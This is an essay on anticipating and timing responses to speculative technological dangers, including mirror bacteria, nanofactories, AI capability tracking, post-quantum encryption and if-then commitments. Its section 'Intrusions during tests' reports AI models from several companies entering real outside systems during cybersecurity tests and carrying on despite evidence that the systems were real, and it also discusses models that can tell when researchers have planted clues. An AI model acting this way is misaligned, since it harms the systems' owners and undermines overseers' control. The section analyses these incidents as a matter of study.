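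Keeping the two teams apart guards against being persuaded by a good story. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and such a break to follow. The second group gave a higher probability, although its scenario included the break that the first group was asked about. Scenario writers can make the same mistake, because each added detail makes a catastrophe easier to imagine even though it makes that exact scenario less likely. The underwriters should therefore estimate the chance of a class of similar events.

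Chemical engineers use a more mechanical method, the hazard and operability study. They go through a design part by part and ask what would happen if there were more of something, less of it, none at all or the reverse. Most speculative technologies have no detailed design, but an assessor can ask the same questions about any general property already known. Asking what happens to a gas that lasts far longer than others might have led somebody to recognize the danger to the ozone layer before 1974.

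An assessor can also estimate how many dangers have not yet been identified. Two teams independently list the dangers of a technology. If one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's dangers. It therefore probably found about half of all the dangers, and since it found 15, this suggests a total of 30. The teams have listed 25 between them, so about 5 remain. Biologists use this calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake, and software engineers have used it to estimate the number of undiscovered bugs.

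The estimate is too low if both teams share the same blind spots. Two groups of chemists in 1930 might have produced almost identical lists of the dangers of CFCs and concluded from the overlap that they had missed very little. Teams with different training would give a better estimate, so it would be worth including an atmospheric scientist even if nobody yet knew how refrigerators could affect the atmosphere.

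## Whether there will be warning in time

Even a danger that everyone has foreseen can arrive before anyone is ready for it. Suppose a family fits an alarm to the gate of its swimming pool. A child can get from the gate to the water in 10 seconds, but a parent needs 20 seconds to run there from the kitchen. The alarm sounds too late for the parent to stop the child from reaching the water, even if it works every time.

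*Warning time* is the time between a recognisable sign of danger and the danger itself. People can use only what is left of it after they have responded:

useful warning = warning time − time needed to respond

The alarm gives the family 10 seconds of warning, but a parent needs 20 seconds to reach the pool, so the parent would arrive 10 seconds too late. Moving the alarm to the kitchen door, which the child passes 15 seconds earlier, would give more warning, and having a parent sit closer to the pool would shorten the response time. Debates about speculative technologies tend to consider only warning time.

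Response times can be long. Suppose a bank needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay secret for 10 years after it sends them. An eavesdropper can store the encrypted records now and read them once a quantum computer can break the code. The last records sent under the old encryption must therefore stay secret until 18 years from now. If the computer arrives in 15 years, the bank is already 3 years late, even though nobody has built anything close to such a machine. The mathematician Michele Mosca made this comparison a standard rule of thumb in planning for quantum computers.

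Preparing several responses at once shortens the total time needed. Kalra and colleagues, the RAND researchers who studied mirror bacteria, want US policymakers to work on legislation, treaties and international engagement in parallel, because each has a long lead time. If these took 3, 6 and 4 years (invented figures), they would take 13 years one after another but 6 years in parallel.

### Gradual dangers and threshold dangers

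A danger is *gradual* if the harm grows with the capability. Carbon nanotubes are an example, because a factory that makes a little dust can harm a few workers before a larger industry harms many. With a *threshold* danger, the harm stays close to zero until the capability passes some point, and then it can be enormous. Mirror life is an example, because mirror molecules cannot multiply, however many chemists make, but a mirror bacterium could.

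How much an accident-free record shows depends on whether the danger grows gradually or appears only at a threshold. Suppose researchers have taken 20 steps towards a technology without an accident. If the danger were gradual, and each step had a 20% chance of causing a visible accident, the chance of 20 harmless steps would be about 1%, so the record is strong evidence against that kind of danger. If the danger appears only at a threshold that nobody has reached, all 20 steps would be harmless whether or not disaster lay ahead, so the record is no evidence either way.

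Sometimes people can see a threshold coming if they measure something other than harm. If each person with a disease infects R others on average, and R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one case will reach on average

1 ÷ (1 − R) people

If each person with a disease infects R others on average, a single case leads to an average outbreak of 2 people at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. Neither outbreak would cause much concern in a city. But another increase of the same size would take R to 1.3, and the disease could then spread through a large share of the population. Counting only the sick would give very little warning of this, but tracking R would show it approaching 1.

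Enrico Fermi's team used the same principle in Chicago in 1942, when it built the first nuclear reactor from layers of graphite and uranium. The physicists measured the neutrons after adding layers and used the trend to predict roughly which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. They could do this because they had a good theory of chain reactions and a quantity that changed smoothly as the reactor approached the threshold.

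Nobody has an equally good measure for mirror life. The nearest equivalent may be the progress of ordinary synthetic cells such as SpudCell. Biologists could record how many generations these cells reproduce for and how much help they need. If the number of generations rose steadily and the help needed fell, that would be a sign that self-sustaining cells were getting closer, although no theory exists for estimating how close.

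### Nanofactories and mirror bacteria compared

The people Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2015 expected a close observer to see dangerous forms of atomically precise manufacturing coming, unless a government developed them in secret. One reasoned that even if development was surprisingly fast, an observer could see substantial advances in the separate capabilities that a nanofactory needs. The interviewees disagreed about how plausible a secret programme was.

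*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022) reached a similar view. Snodin expected an enormous engineering effort that would be obvious for many years, with companies and universities working on it openly, much as they do on AI. Even a secret programme would probably be noticed, because informed people would see that the relevant academics had suddenly stopped publishing.

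Snodin thought this picture was more likely to be wrong for other reasons. The engineering might prove much easier than it looks, most plausibly through rapid progress in moving atoms with microscope tips. AI might also dramatically speed up the research, even before it was powerful enough to transform society.

These exceptions matter more than their probabilities suggest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that progress will be slow and a 10% chance that it will be fast, and that a nanofactory has a 2% chance of arriving within 20 years if progress is slow and a 50% chance if it is fast. The overall chance is then 6.8%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the fast futures. As Snodin notes, anyone preparing for nanofactories in the next 20 years should mostly prepare for surprisingly quick progress. The long warning Snodin expects is typical of futures in which the technology arrives late.

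The interviewees' reassurance that any expert would recognise the signs also depends on some expert looking for them. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organisations devoted to the subject, had a revenue of $2,194 in 2013. Snodin estimated that over the five years before 2022, effective altruists interested in the long-term future together devoted at most half a full-time job to the strategy of advanced nanotechnology.

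The final stage of development could also be much shorter than the earlier ones. Open Philanthropy listed the time between early signs that APM was feasible and its deployment as an open question. If a nanofactory could copy itself in a day, as Phoenix supposed, a very large arsenal might follow the first factory within weeks, even after decades of visible research. A government that waited for a working nanofactory before negotiating arms control would have almost no useful warning.

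Kalra and colleagues are much more pessimistic about mirror life. They conclude that adaptive governance, in which regulators adjust the rules as a technology develops, would provide little protection because there are few reliable early signs. Waiting until a mirror organism exists would be worse, since containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

Mirror bacteria would give less warning than nanofactories. Kalra and colleagues note that the materials are available worldwide and that many countries have the scientific skills. Much of the preparatory work also has innocent purposes, such as making medicines. Outsiders would recognise some milestones, including a mirror ribosome, but these are a poor guide to timing because nobody knows how much work would remain after them.

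The RAND conclusion is strongest for a hardy bacterium. Cooper and Sweere expect the first mirror bacteria to be fragile. If they are right, mirror cells could exist for a time without being able to survive outside a laboratory, and an announcement by their makers during that time would be a very clear warning. It would be unwise to count on this, because the makers might keep quiet, and a cell that seems fragile in one laboratory might find what it needs somewhere else.

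*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a method that researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham have proposed for detecting mirror organisms. Fluorescent probes added to a sample would give off light that twists in a direction that depends on the handedness of the molecules around them. The researchers haven't tested the idea yet, but they can start with ordinary cells, without anyone having to make a mirror organism first.

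This test could detect an escape but would give no warning that somebody was about to make the organism. Its value depends on how fast the organism spreads. If a mirror population doubled every week, detecting it at a thousandth of the size would give about ten more weeks of warning, because ten doublings multiply a population by roughly a thousand. Ten weeks might be enough to sterilise a pond, but probably not to develop and distribute a new medicine.

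### How much a sign is worth

Signs of danger are seldom certain, so an assessor needs to know how far each one should change a probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a research programme will become dangerous within ten years. A certain sign appears early in 80% of the programmes that become dangerous and in 20% of those that do not. Out of 1,000 such programmes, the numbers would be

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
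|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Chance of danger | 80 ÷ 260 ≈ 31% | 20 ÷ 740 ≈ 3% | 10% |

A programme that shows the sign is still more likely to be safe than dangerous, even though the sign is four times as common in dangerous programmes, because there are so many more safe ones. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the probability of danger from 31% to 64%, but two newspaper articles about the same experiment count as only one sign.

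Hearing of no warning signs is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed them. If careful observers find none, the probability could fall from 10% to 3%. If observers miss half of all signs, it falls only to about 7%, and if nobody looks, it stays at 10%.

More reliable signs usually come later. Suppose the sign in the table, which raises the probability of danger to 31%, appears ten years before the danger. Another sign appears in 95% of dangerous programmes and only 1% of the others, which would raise the probability to 91%, but it comes six months before the danger. If an effective response takes three years, the early sign leaves seven years to spare and the late one comes two and a half years too late. People who want to be almost certain before responding would therefore have to prepare so well beforehand that the response takes less than six months. Otherwise, they have to respond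 when danger is only 31% likely.

### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses "canaries" to mean early signs of major advances in AI, after the birds that miners took underground because carbon monoxide overcomes a small bird before it overcomes a person. Cremer and Whittlestone think surveys that ask experts for dates are of limited use, because they don't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. Projects that track AI progress collect many measurements without working out which matter most.

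In Cremer and Whittlestone's method, experts list the milestones on the way to some event, map which milestones depend on which, and then pick out as "canaries" those that underpin many others. They cite training methods such as stochastic gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly makes small corrections to a neural network. They argue that such methods laid the foundation for unexpectedly fast progress in recognising images, translating text and transcribing speech.

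Drexler's soft route to nanofactories begins with machines, made of biological molecules, that put building blocks in chosen positions. Snodin reported in 2022 that nobody had yet done this with structures made from proteins. Doing so would be a natural canary, because the harder machines, the removal of water and the final factory would all come later on that route. Each route needs its own canary, though, because someone who watched only for this one would miss rapid progress with microscope tips, which Snodin considered the most likely way for the engineering to prove easier than expected.

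An early warning sign chosen from a map of dependencies is usually more useful for ruling danger out than for confirming it. Suppose that the danger can't arise without a certain capability, but that the capability also appears in 60% of harmless cases because it has many uses. If the probability of danger starts at 10%, the capability's appearance raises it only to about 16%, while its absence lowers it to zero. If there is a 20% chance that a dangerous programme would manage without the capability, its absence lowers the probability only to about 5%.

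Stochastic gradient descent also shows how hard it is to recognise a canary at the time. Researchers had known the technique for decades before it produced the rapid progress that Cremer and Whittlestone describe, which also needed much more data and computing power. Anyone who had raised the alarm when the technique first appeared would have been far too early. Miners knew what a sick canary meant because they knew how the gas affected birds and people, but nobody has comparable experience with speculative technologies. Cremer and Whittlestone call their own method a prototype.

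They also want canaries to start public debate before a technology is in wide use. A proper debate might take a year or more, so these canaries have to come earlier than ones meant only for regulators.

### AI as a test of close watching

Few technologies have had their milestones tracked as closely as AI, which makes it a good test of whether close tracking gives warning. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers pay skilled people to do tasks in software and related fields, and record how long they take. They then have an AI model try the same tasks and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

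This measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works. METR likens the human times to those of a new employee, because the people it hires don't know the project as well as someone who works on it every day.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The best models then had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and that horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

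The faster rate leaves much less time to act on a warning. Suppose that some danger would appear at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that preparing for it would take a year. Going from 27 hours to 160 takes a little over two and a half doublings. At the old rate, that would take 18 months, leaving 6 months to spare. It would take only about 9 months at the new rate, so the preparations would finish 3 months late even if everyone had read the signs correctly.

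METR also warned, in the title of its November post, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had run into this problem earlier in the year. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) describes how a new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and the forecast already seemed much too low. But the uncertainty range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set contained few long tasks, and for many of those METR had only estimates of how long a person would need.

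A measure that works well while models are weak may fail when people most need it, because they can't use a task to compare strong models if nearly every model succeeds at it. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27 hours reported in November are close to Cotra's original forecast, but they come from different and harder tasks, so they don't show that the forecast was right after all.

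Tasks with checkable answers also fail to measure some abilities that matter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Measurements from everyday work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a time horizon of about three hours at most, roughly a ninth of METR's figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

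Naam is right that 27 hours does not measure ordinary work. An assessor needs the measure that best matches the danger. OpenAI's figures are a better guide to whether AI could replace human researchers, because that work requires judgement on messy problems. Finding flaws in software is closer to METR's tasks, because a program can check whether a flaw is real. The success rate in OpenAI's figures also doubled in seven months, so both sets of figures show rapid improvement.

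Some people who were watching AI closely were still surprised when progress sped up. Earlier in November, a separate METR study of Anthropic had concluded that AI was progressing there about twice as fast as before, mainly with the help of AI. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger was not surprised, so some people could see the signs. But much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released, and somebody who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed.

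Many observers of AI misjudged its speed, even though it has far more of them than atomically precise manufacturing (APM) had in 2015. This weakens the reassurance about nanofactories. AI progress also makes one of Snodin's exceptions more likely, since AI that speeds up AI research may well speed up the design of molecules. The slower work of making and testing those molecules may now be the best source of warning.

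### Whether anything would serve as a fire alarm

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued that there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. His argument was partly about psychology. In a 1968 experiment, psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, compared with a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. People in a group don't want to be the only one to panic. According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm works mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes it socially acceptable to leave.

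Yudkowsky thought no advance in AI would make experts agree that a breakthrough was near. He expected them to disagree until very late, because even people close to a breakthrough often think it is far away, and because after each new achievement people could still say that the hard part was to come.

The reaction to METR's study of Anthropic fits this argument fairly well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several prominent people who became much more alarmed, including Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who saw a reasonable chance of a disaster killing very many people within six months. A sceptic of such scenarios replied that the study left out too much. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying that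 it could help competitors. Cotra, who is also alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. A warning can't produce the shared knowledge that Yudkowsky had in mind if only a few people are allowed to see the full evidence for it.

Companies could agree on a common measure in advance. In November OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and published its own figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes this but points out that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of the progress in that period came from later stages of training. Anyone relying on perplexity for warning would have missed most of that progress.

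The same post quotes Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A smooth rise in a general score can therefore hide the point at which a dangerous capability appears, so developers who set limits based on such capabilities have to test for them directly.

Yudkowsky's argument is too strong if it means that no event can make people act. OpenAI reports that the time its staff spent working on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The growth picked up significantly after the company responded to a hacking incident in July, which involved its agents and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One company's reaction is far from a general response, but it suggests that smaller accidents can speed up the response to larger ones.

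### Intrusions during tests

Several of the accidents in 2026 happened during tests of AI models' cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar intrusions by other companies' models.

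The reassuring interpretation is that these were failures of test design. The models were told to break into systems and falsely assured that the systems were not real. More capable successors should be better at telling a simulation from the real world, and companies can check their network connections. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

On the worrying reading, the models had evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on regardless. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and described the models as pursuing their tasks recklessly. A more capable successor with the same tendency could do much more damage before anybody stopped it. The lack of concealment is then only mildly reassuring, since a weaker model may conceal nothing only because it can't do so effectively.

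The readings differ over whether the cause was poor understanding, which should improve as models become more capable, or a tendency to put the task first, which might not. The incidents alone don't settle this, because either cause would produce them. Suppose we thought there was a 10% chance that successors would be seriously dangerous, and that such incidents were 90% likely this year if so and 60% likely if not. The incidents would then raise the probability of serious danger only to about 14%. Anthropic's finding that the models discounted the evidence around them deserves more weight than the number of intrusions, because it bears directly on the cause.

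Researchers could learn more by putting older and newer models through the same exercise on a sealed network, with clear clues that the target belongs to a real company. If the newer models stopped more often, that would support the reassuring reading, and if they noticed the clues but carried on as often as the older ones, that would support the worrying one. This would work only if the models couldn't tell that the researchers had planted the clues, so it will get harder with each new generation.

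## Deciding when to act and where to stop

A government that restricts a technology early may restrict something harmless, but if it waits, everybody may already depend on the technology. To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people seldom have this knowledge and power at the same time. Early on, they know too little to justify interfering. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

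Collingridge uses the car as an example. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time anyone could count the road deaths and measure the smog, cities had grown up around driving. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this pattern occurs because young technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only when people use them widely and build other things around them.

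The pattern has exceptions. In 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Late control was fairly cheap because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes. Biologists already have a good idea of the danger of mirror bacteria, although nobody can make them. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's dilemma is not a true dilemma. At the least, people can ease it by learning about harms sooner or by keeping the technology easy to change for longer. Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct. For example, a family unsure about a swimming pool could buy an above-ground one, which they can take down in an afternoon.

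### What waiting is worth

Waiting has value if people will learn something in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, it will cause 100 units of harm unless a government restricts it, and restricting it gives up 10 units of benefits. Restricting it now loses 10 units, and never restricting it loses 20 on average. If a study could show for certain whether the technology is dangerous, the government could wait for the result and restrict the technology only if necessary, which would lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average.

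This assumes that the restriction would work just as well after the study. Let q be the chance that a dangerous technology gets out of control before the study is finished. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.2 × (q × 100 + (1 − q) × 10)

Waiting has a lower expected loss than restricting at once as long as q is below 44%. If the harm is 10,000 units instead of 100, that threshold falls to 0.4%. A large, irreversible harm can therefore make waiting the worse choice even when the chance of being too late is small.

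A temporary pause is often better than either waiting or imposing the full restriction immediately. If pausing for the length of the study costs 1 unit, the total expected cost is 3 units, because there is still a 20% chance that the government will need the full restriction. With 100 units at stake, pausing is better than waiting if q is above about 6%, and with 10,000 at stake, that threshold falls to 0.05%.

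In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the chance of learning more later is a reason to delay an irreversible step, such as flooding a valley for a dam, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The argument can also count against restrictions. If a ban lasts long enough for research teams to break up and their skills to disappear, lifting it won't bring them back.

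Waiting to learn whether a technology is dangerous is also useless if the information will never come, either because nobody is studying the technology or because the only decisive experiment is to build it.

In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin opposes speeding up work on advanced nanotechnology, partly because a faster pace might be hard to reverse and waiting would let people learn more. Snodin expects clear warning signs, so favours monitoring and foundational work for now, and tentatively suggests that within three years two or three people should spend at least half their time on the subject.

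Snodin's case for waiting holds only if people could later do the preparatory work quickly or in parallel. Ten people can do 20 person-years of work in two years if they can divide it neatly among themselves. But if diplomats can't negotiate inspections until engineers have worked out what to inspect, and the engineers first need years of training, hiring more people at the last minute will help very little. This is a good reason to do the slowest preparatory work first, even if it isn't the most important.

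### Mosca's rule for encryption

Timing is easier to calculate for encryption than for most dangers. Mosca's rule of thumb is to start replacing a system now if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the system > years until a code-breaking machine

A hospital might need to keep its records secret for 10 years and take 7 years to replace its encryption. If a machine that can break the current encryption arrives in 15 years, the hospital is already two years late, because 10 and 7 add up to 17. A record sent four years from now will be safe, since it needs to stay secret only until year 14. But a record sent six years from now must stay secret until year 16, and the machine will be able to read it in year 15. Everything the hospital sends during the last two years of the replacement will be exposed too early.

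Eavesdroppers can store encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". This means a machine that doesn't exist yet already puts people at risk. An informant who writes to a journalist this year could go to prison in 2041 because a government stored the message and later decrypted it. Better encryption introduced in the meantime can't protect that message, because the government already has a copy under the old encryption. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* points out that stolen biometric data is an especially serious problem, since people can't change their faces the way they change a password.

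Digital signatures, which show who issued a document or a software update, usually allow more time. Nobody can forge one until the machine exists, so the first number in the rule is zero and the hospital has eight years to spare. Some devices are an exception because the code that checks signatures can't be changed after they leave the factory, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. If a power company installs such a device today and keeps it for 20 years, it would accept forged updates from year 15, so buyers should use the device's service life as the first number instead of zero.

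The rule's weak point is the 15-year figure, because nobody knows when the machine will arrive. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives the mainstream range as 5 to 20 years. If every date in that range were equally likely, the machine would have an 80% chance of arriving within the hospital's 17 years. If it arrived in 5 years, some of the records the hospital has sent over the past five years would be exposed, and no upgrade could protect them. An organisation with valuable secrets should therefore plan for an early date instead of the middle of the range.

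The rule also makes no distinction between more and less valuable secrets, which matters because the first machines would be slow. If breaking one key takes about five days, as Gidney estimates, a single machine could break about 73 keys a year. Its owners would be unlikely to spend five days on an ordinary person's purchases, so it makes sense to protect the most valuable data first.

### The timetables in late 2026

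Governments have set their deadlines in roughly this order. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*, a June 2026 executive order gives US federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys, and another year to change their digital signatures. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* sets out the British stages, which begin with a migration plan by 2028. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists the dates for many other countries.

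| | Priority systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal agencies) | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Start of 2031 | 2035 |
| Canada | 2031 | 2035 |
| Australia | 2030 | 2030 |

Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* notes that the European Union's roadmap also gives 2030 as the date for moving critical infrastructure to post-quantum encryption. Google plans to finish its own migration in 2029. From January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must comply with the National Security Agency's list of quantum-resistant methods.

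The US may soon bring its deadlines forward. On 3 December 2026, a day after US agencies announced the discoveries affecting encryption in current use, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. Its existing schedule is to discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Biometric Update reports that NIST will publish a faster schedule but has not yet given dates.

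Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its timetable. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who said that the deadlines were not optional and that nobody should use the possibility that quantum computers "may never turn up" as a defence. Whitehouse is right, because a precaution can be worthwhile long before the danger is certain, and this one also protects against some dangers unrelated to quantum computers.

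Agencies seem unlikely to meet the deadlines. According to MeriTalk, NIST found that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from a standard's publication to its full use. At that pace, the first quantum-resistant standards, which NIST published in 2024, would be in full use between 2034 and 2044. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that none of 24 major agencies had fully carried out three basic preparations: listing their vulnerable systems, estimating the cost and testing the replacements. A former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy said in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* that even 2031 was much too late.

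Some of the work has gone quickly. Whitehouse said that quantum-resistant encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with reputable services and automatic updates will get it without doing anything. Old equipment that somebody has to find and replace by hand will probably take longer.

Moving too early is also risky. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standards, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. Anyone who had rushed to adopt it would have been less safe than before and would have had to migrate again. Engineers can reduce this risk by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both, although the combination is more complicated and may introduce new faults. They can also design systems so that encryption methods are easy to swap. This is Collingridge's advice applied to software,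 and it will still be useful if the new standards turn out to have a flaw.

### Asilomar and the graded restriction

The best-known early limit on a technology began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread, because the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, is related to strains that live in the human gut.

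About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with restrictions that matched the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary care. Riskier work needed sealed laboratories and bacteria so weakened that they would die outside, and a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote detailed rules based on this approach for the research it funded.

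An NIH team then tested the risk directly. In a maximum-security laboratory, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. The bacteria almost never infected the mice, whereas the virus itself did so easily. NIH started to relax the rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. No outbreak from this kind of work is known.

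That result doesn't show that the caution was a mistake. The full pause lasted only seven months, and nobody could say then how likely an epidemic was. In 1978 scientists at the company Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin, so the rules did not delay the first major medicine for long.

The rules had weaknesses that matter for later cases. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results and started again with approved DNA. The conference also left biological weapons off its agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret weapons programme that later used the same techniques.

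### Mirror life and prevention

The limits on mirror life come much earlier, before anyone can make the organism. Several research funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating a mirror bacterium. Such refusals are quick and need no new law, but they affect only people who want those funders' money. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, which it has no power to enforce.

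In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that nearly everyone agrees with the title, but adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than people might expect. Kalra and colleagues suggest that a scientist might go ahead because they reject the warnings or think the risks are controllable, and that a government or other group might do so because it wants a weapon. Better evidence of the danger could persuade the doubters, but it might also make mirror life more attractive as a weapon.

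Kalra and colleagues found few reliable early signs, so their strategy depends on persuading everyone capable of making mirror life not to try. They want the United States to start by persuading the other scientific powers, especially China, through open collaboration and shared risk assessments. Monitoring, verification and measures to reduce the incentive to make mirror life would follow. They reject secrecy, which they consider unworkable and likely to make other countries suspicious.

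The most demanding recommendation from Kalra and colleagues is that the United States commit itself to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that somebody else is doing so. A mirror bacterium that spread through the environment would also threaten the country that released it, so making another in response would deter very little and add another possible source of an accident. The same commitment would be dangerous in an ordinary arms race, where the side without the weapon might lose a war. The case for the commitment is weaker if a government believes it could protect its own people and crops. That may be one reason Kalra and colleagues want strict limits on work on countermeasures, which a rival could mistake for preparation to attack.

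Routine controls could also support these promises. A proposal in The Straits Times is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that suppliers can question a customer who seems to be assembling a mirror genome. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives the same estimate as the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, 10 to 30 years. That should be long enough to set up screening and negotiate a treaty if governments begin soon.

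Nobody can make a mirror organism yet, so the funders' refusals and the call for a moratorium have not really been tested. Ending the restriction would also be harder than it was after Asilomar, when NIH could put the suspect DNA into weakened bacteria and expose a few mice to them. A similar experiment with a hardy mirror bacterium could cause the catastrophe it was meant to study if containment failed even once.

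### If-then commitments

A third approach is to agree on a restriction early but impose it only when a defined capability appears. This is a promising answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because people decide while they still have little to lose, and the restriction burdens them only if the danger gets closer.

AI developers have used such commitments most. Anthropic published the first large framework of this kind in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own. A developer usually starts with a way harm could happen, such as someone with basic scientific training using a model to make a biological weapon. It then works out what the model would have to be able to do and chooses tests for that ability. One common test compares beginners who have the model's help with beginners who have only the internet.

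If a model passes the threshold, the developer promises stronger protection against theft and misuse, and in some frameworks promises to stop until that protection is ready. The threshold has to be lower than the level at which the model becomes dangerous, because capability grows between tests and while engineers install the protection:

threshold = danger level ÷ 2^(months of growth before protection is ready ÷ doubling time in months)

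If a company tests every four months and needs eight months to install the protection, it must allow for twelve months of progress. With capability doubling every four months, the threshold should be an eighth of the danger level. With a doubling time of a year, half would be enough. A company that stopped development as soon as a model passed the threshold would need to allow only for the four months between tests, so it could set the threshold at half even if capability doubled every four months. A promise to stop therefore lets a company avoid restricting models that are still fairly weak.

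Some of the commitments have held, even when the evidence of danger was uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had passed the threshold for help with biological and other weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did much the same two months later with its ChatGPT agent.

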